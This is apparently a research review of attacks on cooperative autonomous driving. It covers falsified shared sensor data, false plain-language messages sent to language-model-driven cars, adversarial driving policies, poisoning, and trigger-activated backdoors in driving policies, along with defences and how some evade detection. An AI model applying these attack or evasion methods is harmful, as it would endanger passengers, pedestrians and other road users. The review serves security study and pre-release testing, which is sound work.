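Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, were the first to attack shared feature maps. They tested up to seven cooperating cars, using real lidar recordings re-rendered to show what other vehicles in the same scene would have detected. The attacker could change each number in its feature map by at most 0.1, and needed only one gradient step per frame because it reused the previous frame's changes. Random noise of the same size had no effect.

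The table gives the detector's average precision out of 100, where a detection counts only if its box closely matches the real vehicle. The number of cars includes the attacker.

| How the receiver combines messages | Attack? | 2 cars | 4 cars | 6 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | No | 82.1 | 89.3 | 92.4 |
| Plain averaging | Yes | 0.9 | 12.9 | 41.8 |
| Graph network using the mean | No | 82.2 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
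| Graph network using the median | No | 82.1 | 87.1 | 90.8 |
| Graph network using the mean | Yes | 7.6 | 52.3 | 76.2 |
| Graph network using the median | Yes | 12.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 |

Each extra honest sender weakens the effect of a false message, but adding attackers reverses this. With three attackers among six cars, precision under the mean-based network fell to 51.6 when the attackers worked separately and 35.1 when they planned together. Adversarial training raised precision for four cars with one attacker from 52.3 to 90.0, but the same model scored 75.3 against three attackers. A model trained against three attackers scored 88.5 and lost less than half a point in normal conditions, so it is worth training against more attackers than one expects.

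An attacker without the victim's model did much worse. Tu and colleagues trained a substitute model, but attacks built with it had almost no effect until they adapted it using intercepted messages. Even then, the attack on two cars lowered precision only from 82.2 to 72.5.

### Where the median helps and where it fails

Suppose four uncompromised cars report that a stopped lorry is 40 m away, and a compromised car reports 100 m. The mean of the five reports is (4 × 40 + 100) / 5 = 52 m, while the median, the middle value, is 40 m.

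A 12 m error can cause a collision. A receiver travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs to brake at 5 m/s² to stop in 40 m, but at only 3.8 m/s² to stop in 52 m. If it relied on the mean and nothing corrected the estimate, it would brake at the lower rate and hit the lorry at about 35 km/h. The attacker can also make the mean arbitrarily wrong by reporting a larger distance. For example, a report of 400 m would raise the mean to 112 m but leave the median at 40 m.

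The median fails when false reports outnumber honest ones. If two of the five cars are compromised, the median is still 40 m, but if three are, it jumps to 100 m. Compromising three cars in the same place is difficult, but an attacker who can make one car pose as several needs to compromise only one. Certificates help prevent this if a car cannot use several at once.

Voting also fails when only one car can see the obstacle. If the lorry stands just beyond a bend, one car may report it at 40 m while four others honestly report nothing, and the vote then discards the only report of the lorry. Counting only the cars with a view of the spot solves that problem, but it leaves a group of one, in which a single false report is a majority. Collaborative perception is also most useful for hidden spots like this. Tu and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. With four or six cars and no attack,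 the median scored two to three points below the mean because it discards information.

Real measurements differ slightly, too. An attacker whose false value stays within that spread can shift the median a little without standing out.

### Inventing and hiding vehicles

Tu and colleagues' attack caused errors throughout the scene. Zhang, Jin and colleagues wanted an attacker to be able to invent or hide one vehicle at a chosen place. When they reproduced the earlier attack, it created about 56 false objects per frame, many of them off the road, and affected a chosen spot in only 14 to 22 percent of cases.

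The tests covered 300 simulated scenarios for each of two goals, inventing a vehicle and hiding one, with three to five cooperating cars and the target within 30 m of the victim. When the cars shared lidar points, the attacker computed where its laser beams would have landed if the false scene were real, and sent those points. Inventing a vehicle worked in 86 percent of scenarios and hiding one in 87 percent. When the cars shared feature maps, the figures were 90 and 99 percent. The test for invention was lenient, since any overlap between a detected box and the target spot counted. When the cars shared lists of detected objects, adding a vehicle was trivial, but hiding one almost never worked because an honest car still reported it.

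The attacker must also prepare each false message within the lidar's cycle of about 100 milliseconds. Preparing one from the preceding frame took 89 milliseconds on an in-car computer.

The team drove three Lincoln cars with lidar and V2X radios at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, and recorded eight staged scenarios. They then replayed the data with the attacks added and passed the results to Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one scenario, a false vehicle appeared in 76 percent of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped the turning car to let it pass. In another, the attack hid a vehicle approaching a merging car for the first 45 frames. The attack failed in the last five frames, too late to prevent a collision in the emulation.

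A false vehicle mainly endangers the victim's passengers and the drivers behind, who have to react to needless braking. Hiding a real vehicle also endangers that vehicle's occupants. Pedestrians were easier to hide than vehicles because they reflect few laser points and the detector assigns them lower confidence even without an attack.

### Small shifts that add up

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that shifts the apparent position of one real vehicle by at most 0.5 m in each of three successive frames. A single shift is harmless, but the victim's tracking software registers the series as sideways motion, and its prediction software extends that motion into a predicted lane change. In tests, the shifts caused a tracking error of about 1.4 m, which grew to 3 to 5 m after prediction.

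They replayed recorded scenes and counted how often the vehicle's predicted path came within 3 m of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking in typical driving software. This happened in 19 to 50 percent of the simulated scenes, depending on the perception model and the attacker's knowledge, but in only 7 to 11 percent of the scenes recorded by real vehicles. The 50 percent in their abstract comes from the simulated scenes.

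The team then let the victim react in the CARLA simulator. Shifting a neighbouring vehicle towards the victim's lane caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 runs and cut the victim's speed by 52 percent on average within a second. Shifting a stopped vehicle out of the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst of these, the victim was still moving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left before impact.

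### Messages in plain language

*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how false messages affect cars that cooperate in natural language. Four cars, each controlled by a language model, drove through 32 dangerous scenarios in the CARLA simulator among other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The driving score in the table, out of 100, combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other faults.

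| Condition | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, no attack | 55.9 | Not reported |
| No cooperation | 34.7 | Not reported |
| Blocked messages | 39.6 | Not tested |
| Delayed or repeated old messages | 42.3 | 46.3 |
| False content | 30.3 | 51.3 |
| False content from several forged senders | 35.1 | 52.6 |

When messages contained false content, the cars did worse than if they had never cooperated. Blocking messages hurt the score less, but the measure of collisions with pedestrians, who have no part in the exchange, rose from 0.37 to 0.88, above the 0.65 for cars that did not cooperate. One explanation is that the cars had come to depend on messages and drove badly without them.

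The defence uses three language-model checks. The first screens messages for harmful content, the second compares them with the receiver's own camera images, and the third compares each sender's messages with those from other senders and with its own earlier ones. Gao and colleagues report a 69 percent relative improvement against false content, which is a gain of 21 points.

The checks are too slow for traffic. The best-performing model took 0.74 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 10 m, while Gao and colleagues put the requirement at 0.02 to 0.5 seconds. Their simulator paused until every model had finished, so the recovered scores do not include the effect of the delay. Old messages were also hard to detect because their content had once been true.

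### Choosing which message to falsify

An attacker with limited access would want to know which message does most damage. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, answer with the gradients of the victim's policy. For agent i receiving a message from agent j, they compute:

P(i, j) = Σₖ | ∂L/∂mₖ |

Here mₖ is the k-th number in the message and L measures how far the attacker has pushed the agent from its preferred action. A large P means small changes to that message strongly affect the agent. The attacker picks the agent whose highest-P messages have the largest total P, and falsifies those messages only when the total exceeds a threshold.

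The tests used five simple game environments, two of them versions of a road junction, and agents that either shared everything they observed or had learned what to signal. The full method did best in 15 of the 30 test conditions, where it beat earlier attacks by 42 percent on average. In almost every condition, choosing messages by P worked about as well as choosing them at random, or better. Some teams scored higher under attack than without it, which suggests they were poorly trained, so the results provide little evidence about well-trained driving agents. A developer could use the same ranking to decide which messages to check first.

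### Comparing reports

*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, argues that designers should treat consistency checks between cars as a core requirement. Zhang, Jin and colleagues propose a check in which each car also sends a map that labels patches of road as free, occupied or unknown. A vehicle detected on ground that an honest car has labelled free is probably invented, while occupied ground with no detected vehicle may contain an unreported one.

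They report that the check caught 91.5 percent of attacks with under 3 percent false alarms, although their breakdown by type of attack gives 81 to 84 percent. It needs at least one honest car with a view of the spot. It is also weaker for people than for cars. It caught only about 38 percent of the pedestrians missing from the combined picture, whether an attack or an ordinary miss was the cause, with roughly 14 percent false alarms. (The paper appears to have swapped the labels of these two rates.)

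The check misses most attacks that shift a car's apparent position slightly. Moving a car 4 m long and 2 m wide 0.5 m to one side makes 2 m² of the road it occupies look empty, and the check ignores conflicts below about 2.7 m² to allow for honest error. In Zhang, Zhang and Mao's multi-frame tests, it caught 5 to 13 percent of attacks. Checks on whole feature maps did no better, because the attack changes well under 1 percent of the map.

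The same researchers' defence, PoseGuard, examines only vehicles that could change the car's driving decision and compares the senders' data for each one separately. It caught 58 to 84 percent of the attacks in simulated scenes and about half in real recordings. Its threshold allows false alarms in 5 percent of normal cases, which would be frequent for a car that checks ten times a second. However, an earlier filter skips vehicles on which the car's own sensors agree with the group. PoseGuard mostly detects the amplification that attackers use to make their false features outweigh honest ones. Attacks without this amplification usually escaped detection but also succeeded less often.

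These checks generally treat the receiver's own sensors as a reliable reference. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption, since those sensors may also have been attacked, and compares each frame with the one before. In the paper's data, the similarity between successive frames was normally about 0.8 and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack. For each frame, the receiver splits the cars into two groups and checks each group's combined picture against the last good one. A group passes only if it contains no attacker, so a car that is never in a passing group is probably compromised. The receiver can also estimate the number of attackers from the pass rate, which is about 2⁻ᵏ for k attackers when the groups are random. A rate of one quarter therefore suggests two attackers.

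The method restored detection precision to 79 to 87 percent of its level before the attack. But it assumes the first frame is correct, and a vehicle that drifts by half a metre per frame would probably look similar enough to pass.

### Trust scores and false accusations

A receiver can also keep a running trust score for each sender, lower it after every disagreement, and give less weight to senders with low scores. The method assumes that a car which disagrees with the others is at fault. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this assumption without sending any messages.

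The TrustFlip attack places a physical object that lidar detects from some directions and misses from others. One honest car fails to detect the object while the others detect it, so the defence marks that car as suspicious. Across simulated and real recorded data, this happened in up to 88 percent of scenarios, and average precision fell by up to 6 points. If the defence excluded the only car that could see a pedestrian, the group would no longer detect that pedestrian.

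Full-size prototypes and 3D-printed miniatures gave the intended lidar readings, but the effect on the group's trust scores was measured on the datasets. The attacker also needs detailed advance knowledge of the perception model and the defence. In Liu and colleagues' remedy, each car flags areas where its own perception is doubtful and leaves them out of the trust calculation. This cut the attack's success by 35 to 100 percent. They found that the problem stems from a trade-off, since a check sensitive enough to catch subtle false messages also penalises honest disagreement between cars.

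### Certified limits on false messages

A certificate here is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can push the car's action outside a stated range. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-agent Communication* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to agents that communicate. The agent runs its policy on several small subsets of the messages and combines the resulting actions.

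Suppose a car receives five messages, one of them false, and runs its policy on each of the ten possible pairs, six of which contain only honest messages. If the car brakes by the median of the ten results, its braking must lie between the weakest and strongest that pairs of honest messages would produce, whatever the false message contains. With groups of three, only four of the ten groups exclude the false message, so the guarantee no longer holds. With two false messages out of five, the guarantee holds only if the car runs its policy on single messages, three of which are honest.

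However, each run uses less information, so a policy that needs three reports to understand a junction cannot have the guarantee in this example. This method also doesn't help with the hidden lorry, because most honest subsets would leave out the one car that can see it. A certificate limits the effect of false messages, but a driver who relies on it still depends on what the honest cars know.

### Members that secretly misbehave

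Computer scientists call a group member *Byzantine* if it keeps operating and appears normal while behaving arbitrarily. Its messages may be consistent. For example, a car could announce at a junction that it will give way and then drive on. Filtering messages can't prevent this harm, because it comes from how the car drives.

Sun and Wang (2026) study this case mathematically in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*. In their model, a central policy plans an action for every agent. The compromised agents, a fixed set, see the plan and may deviate from their own part of it. The learner observes the plan, the reward and the next state, but not which agents are compromised or what actions the agents took.

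Sun and Wang measure safety by the return that a policy guarantees against the worst possible behaviour of the compromised agents, W(π). The best guarantee available is v*, and mₖ is the return that the team actually received in trip k. Over K trips, the shortfall in guaranteed return splits exactly into two parts:

Σ (v* − W(πₖ)) = Σ (v* − mₖ) + Σ (mₖ − W(πₖ))

The left side depends on the policies the team used but not on the attackers' behaviour, which affects both terms on the right. The first term compares the best guarantee with the return the team received. The second, the response gap, measures how much lower the attackers could have made that return.

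Suppose a team of vehicles has two plans for crossing a junction. The first earns 10 if car 3 gives way and 0 if it does not. The second relies on no other car and always earns 7, so the best guaranteed return is v* = 7. Car 3 is compromised, but it gives way on 100 trips in a row while the team uses the first plan. The shortfall in guaranteed return is 100 × (7 − 0) = 700, which is the sum of two parts. The first part is 100 × (7 − 10) = −300, which is negative because the team did better than its best guarantee. The second part, the response gap, is 100 × (10 − 0) = 1,000.

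The records of those 100 trips would be identical if car 3 were honest. Sun and Wang prove in general that no learning method can remove this uncertainty from such records alone. In their algorithm, the first part grows only with the square root of the number of trips, even though the algorithm doesn't identify the compromised agents, but the response gap remains.

The model is simpler than real traffic, with one central planner and a finite set of states that everyone can observe. The result still matters to operators, because months of cooperative driving without an incident cannot rule out a car that is waiting for a better moment to attack.

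## Other road users who attack by how they drive

A driver with no access to a car's sensors, messages or software can still change what the car observes, because the driver's own vehicle is part of the scene. The sensor readings are accurate and the message signatures are valid, but the car's policy handles the driver's behaviour badly. An *adversarial policy* is a way of behaving, usually learned, that makes another agent fail like this. It exploits an accidental weakness from training, whereas in a backdoor attack a manoeuvre triggers behaviour that someone planted.

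### Training an attacker against a fixed policy

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated robots in two-player contests. They froze the weights of victims that had learned by self-play, then trained an opponent against them by ordinary reinforcement learning. The opponent could not see inside the victims' networks, but it learned to win reliably in less than 3 percent of the training steps the victims had needed.

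Freezing the victim is what makes the attack cheap. With A for the attacker and V for the victim, the attacker's world behaves as follows:

P_A(s′ | s, a_A) = Σ over a_V of π_V(a_V | o_V) · P(s′ | s, a_A, a_V)

To the attacker, the victim's choices are part of the environment, like friction or the shape of the road. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary single-agent problem, without the non-stationarity that makes multi-agent training hard.

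Gleave and colleagues' attackers won without becoming strong players. They behaved in ways that gave the victim observations unlike those in its training, which pushed activations in the victim's network outside their usual range. A car attacking in a similar way might drift between lanes in a manner that no driver did during the victim's training.

In a contest, the attacker's reward is the victim's loss, but drivers are not opponents, so road studies have to invent a reward. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) gave the attacker 1 point if only the victim crashed, 0.5 if both did, and −1 if only the attacker did. This was meant to produce an attacker that drives properly itself, but it can reward ramming more than subtlety. Ramming that is certain to crash both cars earns 0.5, while a subtle manoeuvre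 that makes the victim crash alone 40 percent of the time earns 0.4 on average.

### Neutral cars and a car that leaves its lane

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an attacker can do harm without taking part in the victim's task, like a car that is just on the same road. Their attackers don't know the victims' policies or rewards, never see the whole scene, and learn how the victims fared only at the end of a run. The reward is therefore based on ways a task can fail, mainly damage and delay. A second network uses the attackers' own observations to estimate how much each step contributed, and is trained to make these estimates add up to the final result.

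The driving tests used Highway-env, a simplified simulator without cameras or lidar, with three attacking cars and two other vehicles. On a motorway, the success rate of three victims fell from 100 to 12 percent. At a junction, a single victim's success rate fell from 72 to 28 percent, though this driver was already weak, failing more than a quarter of the time without an attack. On four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, the victims' win rate fell from 95–100 percent to 0–10 percent, although the neutral units could not harm them directly.

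Peng and colleagues don't report what the neutral cars did on the road, or how many failures were crashes and how many were late arrivals. The split between crashes and late arrivals matters because a crash can injure passengers and bystanders, while a blocked car mostly causes delay.

*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Policies* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) used a more realistic setting, a T-junction in the CARLA simulator, where two victims drove from front-camera images. One version of the attacking car earned a reward for collisions and for leaving its lane, and another only for leaving its lane. The victims never hit each other in the baseline test, but with an attacker present, their rate of collisions with cars rose to between 10 and 22 percent. The test had only five episodes, so the exact figures mean little.

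The lane-leaving attacker caused as many collisions as the other attacker against one victim and more against the second, which suggests that strange driving can be enough to cause collisions even when the attacker is not aiming to hit anyone. That driving is also illegal, and none of these three studies makes the attacker obey traffic law. They are therefore better evidence that behaviour alone can defeat a policy than that lawful behaviour can.

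Few attacks target cooperative driving through the way another road user drives. Demontis and colleagues list two by Alzubaidi and colleagues. In both, an agent in the traffic attacks after the victims' training has ended. One attack pushes the victims towards a state the attacker has chosen, and the other lowers their reward.

### Several attackers working together

When one car cuts in on another, the second car still has room to escape, but two more cars alongside block its way out. Liang and Zheng (2025), in *MARL-OT*, trained three cars to cooperate in this way to test driving software.

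The attackers first learn to approach and surround a stand-in target, which learns to evade them, in an empty space without roads. This training takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card. In the MetaDrive simulator, their movements are converted into ordinary manoeuvres such as braking or changing lane. When an attacker comes within 3.5 m of the target, it switches to a scripted sequence based on US studies of real crashes, such as cutting in and then braking, and real drivers do sometimes cut in this close. Another rule makes attackers brake before they hit anything or leave the road, though they don't always stop in time.

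The table gives the percentage of runs in which at least two nearby cars caused a rule-based driver on a four-lane road to crash or do something dangerous, such as reversing in its lane.

| Road | Cooperating attackers | Trained attackers, no cooperation | Random manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 11.1 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Roundabout | 10.3 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Straight | 10.1 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Crossroads | 9.3 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
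| Merge | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.4 |

Liang and Zheng's headline figure, 136.2 percent more violations than the best earlier method, comes from the T-junction. Cooperation added almost nothing at the merge, probably because the narrowing road already leaves the target little room.

In some failures, the target stopped and did not move again. In one run, two attackers collided beside the target, and it stayed where it was until time ran out, although the road ahead had cleared. In another run, the target drove off the road to avoid being boxed in.

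They also tested a driver trained by reinforcement learning. It failed more often than the rule-based driver in all 21 combinations of road type and lane count. On three-lane crossroads, its failure rate was 41.5 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for the rule-based driver. In *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021), however, two learned drivers withstood attacks better than two planners that compute their actions from a model of the traffic. A single attacker found no weakness in the learned driver trained with PPO. Attacks succeeded much more often with two or three attackers. Whether learned drivers are more vulnerable seems to depend on which drivers are compared.

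### What an attacker would need on a real road

Most of these attackers practised against the same policy they attacked. They didn't need its weights, but they had to run it many times. Peng and colleagues' method took about 2 million episodes on one StarCraft II map. If an attack on Gigaflow needed 3 percent as much experience as the policy's own training, the share Gleave and colleagues found, it would take up to 48 million km of driving. That would cost less than $240 in simulation at Gigaflow's prices, but it isn't feasible on public roads.

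The barrier to this kind of attack is getting a working copy of the victim's driving algorithm, which a supplier or insider may have. Peng and colleagues leave to future work whether an attack learned against one algorithm works on another. Liang and Zheng's attackers trained only against the stand-in, so they needed no copy, but they relied partly on scripted manoeuvres and knew the exact position of every car involved. The attacker also has to be in a vehicle in view of the victim's cameras. More attackers do more damage but, as Peng and colleagues point out, are easier to detect.

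Patient observation is an easier method. People who drive near robotaxis every day may notice that a certain kind of cut-in makes the cars brake hard, and they can repeat it without training a model. The braking jolts the passengers and endangers the driver behind.

### A teammate that turns

A compromised car can also attack the cars it cooperates with by how it drives. In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues took control of one agent's actions and left its teammates untouched. Team reward fell by between 33 and 89.6 percent. The tests used two simple games in which agents move to landmarks and a three-against-three battle in StarCraft II, and did not involve driving.

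One attack replaces the agent's preferred action only when the agent strongly prefers it over the others. Another estimates how the teammates would respond to each possible action and chooses the one that changes their behaviour most. In StarCraft II, interfering at a quarter of the time steps cut the win rate from 95.5 percent to between 13.5 and 52.8 percent, depending on the attack and how much the attacker knew.

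It is unclear how much of this harm comes from manipulation and how much from the loss of a useful teammate. Peng and colleagues raise this objection to a similar attack in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), noting that a single agent acting at random already made teams fail far more often. Results from Liu, McCalmon and colleagues partly support the objection. In the landmark game, three agents normally covered 1.61 landmarks on average. When one agent misbehaved at every step, the average fell to 0.50 with random behaviour and 0.49 with the calculated attack. When it misbehaved at a quarter of the steps, the calculated attack did more harm, reducing the average to 1.01, compared with 1.31 for random behaviour.

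In a platoon of lorries, the difference between random braking and braking at calculated moments may not matter much, because random braking also endangers the other lorries.

### Are self-play drivers easier to fool?

A driving policy trained by self-play may be vulnerable to people who try to make it crash. It trains among copies of itself that gain nothing from another's crash, so it doesn't meet drivers who aim to cause one. A person who breaks the conventions the copies share also puts the policy in unfamiliar situations. Gleave and colleagues showed that policies trained by self-play could lose to opponents that barely played at all.

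However, large-scale training includes a lot of odd behaviour, such as the red-light running and wrong-way driving in Gigaflow's traffic. A policy trained this way should cope with much of the behaviour that would confuse one trained with copies of itself that all drive politely.

Two results suggest that training among varied road users is not enough to protect a driving policy from attack. In Liang and Zheng's tests, random manoeuvres caused far fewer failures than trained attackers on every type of road, so a policy could train on a lot of random driving and still rarely encounter the dangerous kind. Peng and colleagues' StarCraft II victims had trained among neutral units that behaved at random, but this did not protect them when those units learned to attack. Gigaflow's randomisation is richer than either, since its agents pursue real goals under different rewards. But none of these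 studies trained an attacker against a self-play driver of that scale, so we don't know how well this richer variety would protect it. I expect such a driver to be harder to beat than the ones tested so far, but not immune.

Another remedy is to make self-play more like human driving. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchors the learner to a reference model trained on recorded human driving. At each step, the training objective subtracts a penalty, λ · D(π ‖ π_ref), where D measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the reference model's. If the reference model would brake with probability 0.8 and otherwise accelerate, a policy that brakes with probability 0.7 receives a penalty of about 0.03λ, while one that brakes with probability 0.2 receives 0.83λ. Small differences are penalized only lightly, so the policy can still learn from its own collisions.

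Anchoring raised the score on a standard realism test from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741, while the reference model scored 0.766. The test measures resemblance to recorded drivers, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge is not the same as safety. The gain was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, from 0.648 to 0.729, but the measures do not account for whether people keep to pavements and crossings.

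Anchoring should reduce accidental conflicts with ordinary drivers, as the similar method of Cornelisse and colleagues did, but Chang and colleagues did not test it against deliberate attackers. Anchoring could make a policy more vulnerable to them, because traffic that behaves like typical humans contains fewer of the erratic drivers that Gigaflow's policy had to handle.

### People who stand in the way

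A person on foot can carry out the simplest attack on a driverless car, which is to make it stop. In July 2023 activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo robotaxis, which then stopped. In autumn 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo car in the same city and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited. The harm fell on her and on anyone stuck behind the car.

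Neither case exposed a flaw in a learned policy. Anyone willing to stand in front of a car that will not hit people can keep it from moving, whether its driving policy is learned or written by hand. Human drivers are harder to block partly because a pedestrian can't be sure what they will do.

Gigaflow's simulated pedestrians have their own destinations, so none has a reason to stand in the road indefinitely. In Chang and colleagues' main experiments, pedestrians only replay recorded paths. A policy trained in these simulations may respond less predictably than a written rule would to someone determined to block its path, perhaps by creeping forward or swerving into another lane.

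Developers could add road users who deliberately block the car to the training, but they would then have to choose how strongly to reward progress. A higher reward frees the trapped passenger sooner, but it also teaches the car to edge towards a person who won't move, and the car may be unable to tell a harasser from someone who has fallen or hasn't noticed it. That would shift the risk from passengers to bystanders. It seems better to leave such cases to remote staff and the police than to train the car to make people give way.

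Baiting is closer to an adversarial policy. Someone who steps towards the kerb and back can make a cautious car brake repeatedly. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues note that pedestrians can affect a car's camera image only in physically realistic ways, but this doesn't rule out feints. The experiments described here all used vehicles or game units as attackers, so it is unknown how well a pedestrian following a learned policy could bait a car.

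### The same attack as a test before release

Unlike a stranger on the road, a developer has a copy of the driving policy and can run it millions of times. Engineers can freeze a candidate version, train attackers against it, and study the crashes before the software reaches a street. Liang and Zheng also built their method for testing. It uses the same trained attackers on every driver, and they sent their failure cases to MetaDrive's developers.

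A useful test has to separate failures of the policy from crashes that no driver could have avoided. *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery* counts only accidents for which the tested car is responsible. Liang and Zheng had five experienced testers rate the realism of their scenarios, and the median rating was above 4 out of 5 for every type of road. The testers found some scenarios unrealistic, including one in which a car crawled along as if blocking the target on purpose. They were right about ordinary traffic, but an attacker might drive that way.

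Fixing the problems the test finds is harder. Sharif and Marijan retrained their two victims with each attacker in turn, and the rates of collision with cars were as follows.

| Attacker's reward | Car 1 before retraining | Car 1 after | Car 2 before retraining | Car 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving its lane | 19% | 8% | 22% | 7% |
| Collisions and leaving its lane | 19% | 26% | 10% | 39% |

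Retraining against the more aggressive attacker made both cars perform worse. Sharif and Marijan think the victims collided too constantly to learn how to avoid a collision. In Peng and colleagues' test on a StarCraft II map, retraining raised the win rate under attack from 0 to 80 percent but lowered it in normal play from 95 to 35 percent, a trade no operator would accept for a car. Srinivasan and colleagues' retrained driver earned more reward and lasted longer among attackers, but they tested it only in the kind of traffic it had retrained in.

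A defence can also fail once the attacker adapts. One of the defences Peng and colleagues tried, PATROL, kept a StarCraft II victim's win rate at 82 percent under attack. The win rate fell to 38 percent when they changed the number of attackers and retrained them. *Investigating Adversarial Policy Learning for Robust Agents in Automated Driving Highway Simulations* (2024) therefore trains the attacker, then the victim, then the attacker again.

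If a policy has no failures in 200 test runs, the number Liang and Zheng used, its true failure rate against the attacker tested could still be as high as about 1.5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The result puts no limit on the failure rate against a different attacker. The test is best at showing that a policy is not ready, and it takes few enough runs that developers have little excuse for skipping it.

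## Tampering with training

The attacks described so far don't require tampering with training. An attacker can also corrupt the data, rewards or simulator from which a policy learns, which researchers call *poisoning*. Some poisoning makes a policy drive badly. A *backdoor* is harder to notice, because the policy drives normally until a particular pattern, the *trigger*, appears in its observations, and then does something the attacker chose.

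*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) found no known case of anyone poisoning a real autonomous vehicle's training. It also argues that plain poisoning is unlikely to reach the road because the developer would notice the model performing worse. That is probably right about crude sabotage, but it is less reassuring about tampering with rewards. Sisask and colleagues found in Tartu that an accidental flaw in the reward can teach a car to swing into the oncoming lane to avoid a stop line. An insider could introduce a similar flaw on purpose, and colleagues might take it for a bug.

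### Where an attacker could get in

Few developers produce all of their own training data. *BadNets* (2017) showed that a dishonest training contractor could sabotage a traffic-sign classifier by adding a small mark to some of the training images and changing their labels. The finished network misread more than 98 percent of marked signs, and some of its neurons responded only to the mark.

An attacker can also tamper with the rewards and stored experience used in reinforcement learning. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a study of learned controllers for mobile-phone networks, distinguishes two kinds of attack. One alters observations and rewards while the agent gathers experience, and the other changes the stored record afterwards. The table applies this distinction to driving.

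| Entry point | What an attacker could change | Training most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets, labelling firms | Recorded actions, rewards and traffic | Policies trained on recorded driving |
| Data loggers in test cars | Measurements, before anyone stores them | Controllers tuned on fleet data |
| Model updates uploaded by cars | Network weights | Learning shared between vehicles |
| Simulators from outside | Rewards, simulated traffic, physics | Self-play |
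| Pretrained networks | Network weights | Camera perception |
| Training contractors | All of the above | Any |

Self-play without human data removes one of these routes. Gigaflow had no driving records to poison, though its simulator and reward code still needed protection. Adding even a little human data reopens the route. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their anchor policy on 30 minutes of recorded driving, so corrupting three minutes would affect 10 percent of the data. No one has tested whether that would be enough to plant a backdoor in the final policy.

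### How a backdoor forms beside normal driving

In most training episodes, a car joining a motorway earns a high return for waiting and a low one for pulling out in front of a lorry. The attacker slips in a few episodes that contain the trigger and reverses the rewards in those alone. If p is the share of poisoned episodes, training in effect maximises:

(1 − p) · E[ G | no trigger ] + p · E[ G′ | trigger ]

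G is the genuine return and G′ is the return under the attacker's rewards. Because the trigger is part of the observation, one network can do well on both terms by driving properly when the trigger is absent and dangerously when it is present. When p is small, learning the second task only slightly reduces performance on the first.

Ordinary testing measures only the first term. If the trigger arises by chance in one journey in a million, a developer who runs 10,000 test journeys has a 99 percent chance of never encountering it. The attacker also faces a drawback, because a fleet that makes a million journeys would set off the backdoor by accident about once on average.

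### Backdoors set off by nearby traffic

In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) attacked a controller with the same job as the ones in the 100-car test on Interstate 24. In their traffic simulator, one automated car on a one-lane or two-lane circuit kept human-driven traffic flowing smoothly. They retrained the controller on a mixture of genuine and poisoned data. The triggers were certain combinations of the surrounding cars' positions and speeds, which a malicious driver could partly bring about. They chose trigger values close to those of genuine traffic, so that the poisoned data did not stand out.

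One backdoor made the car slow down and speed up so that the traffic waves returned, which delays everyone on the road. Another made it accelerate into the vehicle ahead, which endangers the people in both vehicles. Normal reward fell by at most 1 percent.

A trigger that consists of a single moment can occur by accident, so Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, spread theirs over a short sequence of movements by a nearby car. Their policy can recognize the sequence because it has a memory, which it needs because vehicles hide one another from view. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker needs only a car within the victim's sight, not physical or radio access to the victim. In three simulated driving scenarios, the backdoor succeeded more than 98.5 percent of the time, while normal performance changed by no more than 3.1 percent.

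In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the combined paths of several vehicles as the trigger. Their attacker has less power over training than a contractor would, because it can alter the dataset, as a labelling firm could, but does not know which learning algorithm the developer will use. They attacked five driving agents trained by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored records without driving. The researchers call the agents end-to-end, but the agents received processed information about nearby traffic from the MetaDrive simulator, not camera images.

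The attackers poisoned 10 percent of the records to teach the agent to turn left suddenly or brake suddenly. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which the agent failed to reach its destination. It covers two of their three patterns of movement and the learning algorithm with the fullest reported results.

| Task | Trained on clean data | Simplest pattern, no trigger | Simplest pattern, trigger | Most coordinated pattern, no trigger | Most coordinated pattern, trigger |
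|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Medium | 23 | 15 | 100 | 34 | 73 |
| Hard | 18 | 33 | 100 | 21 | 56 |

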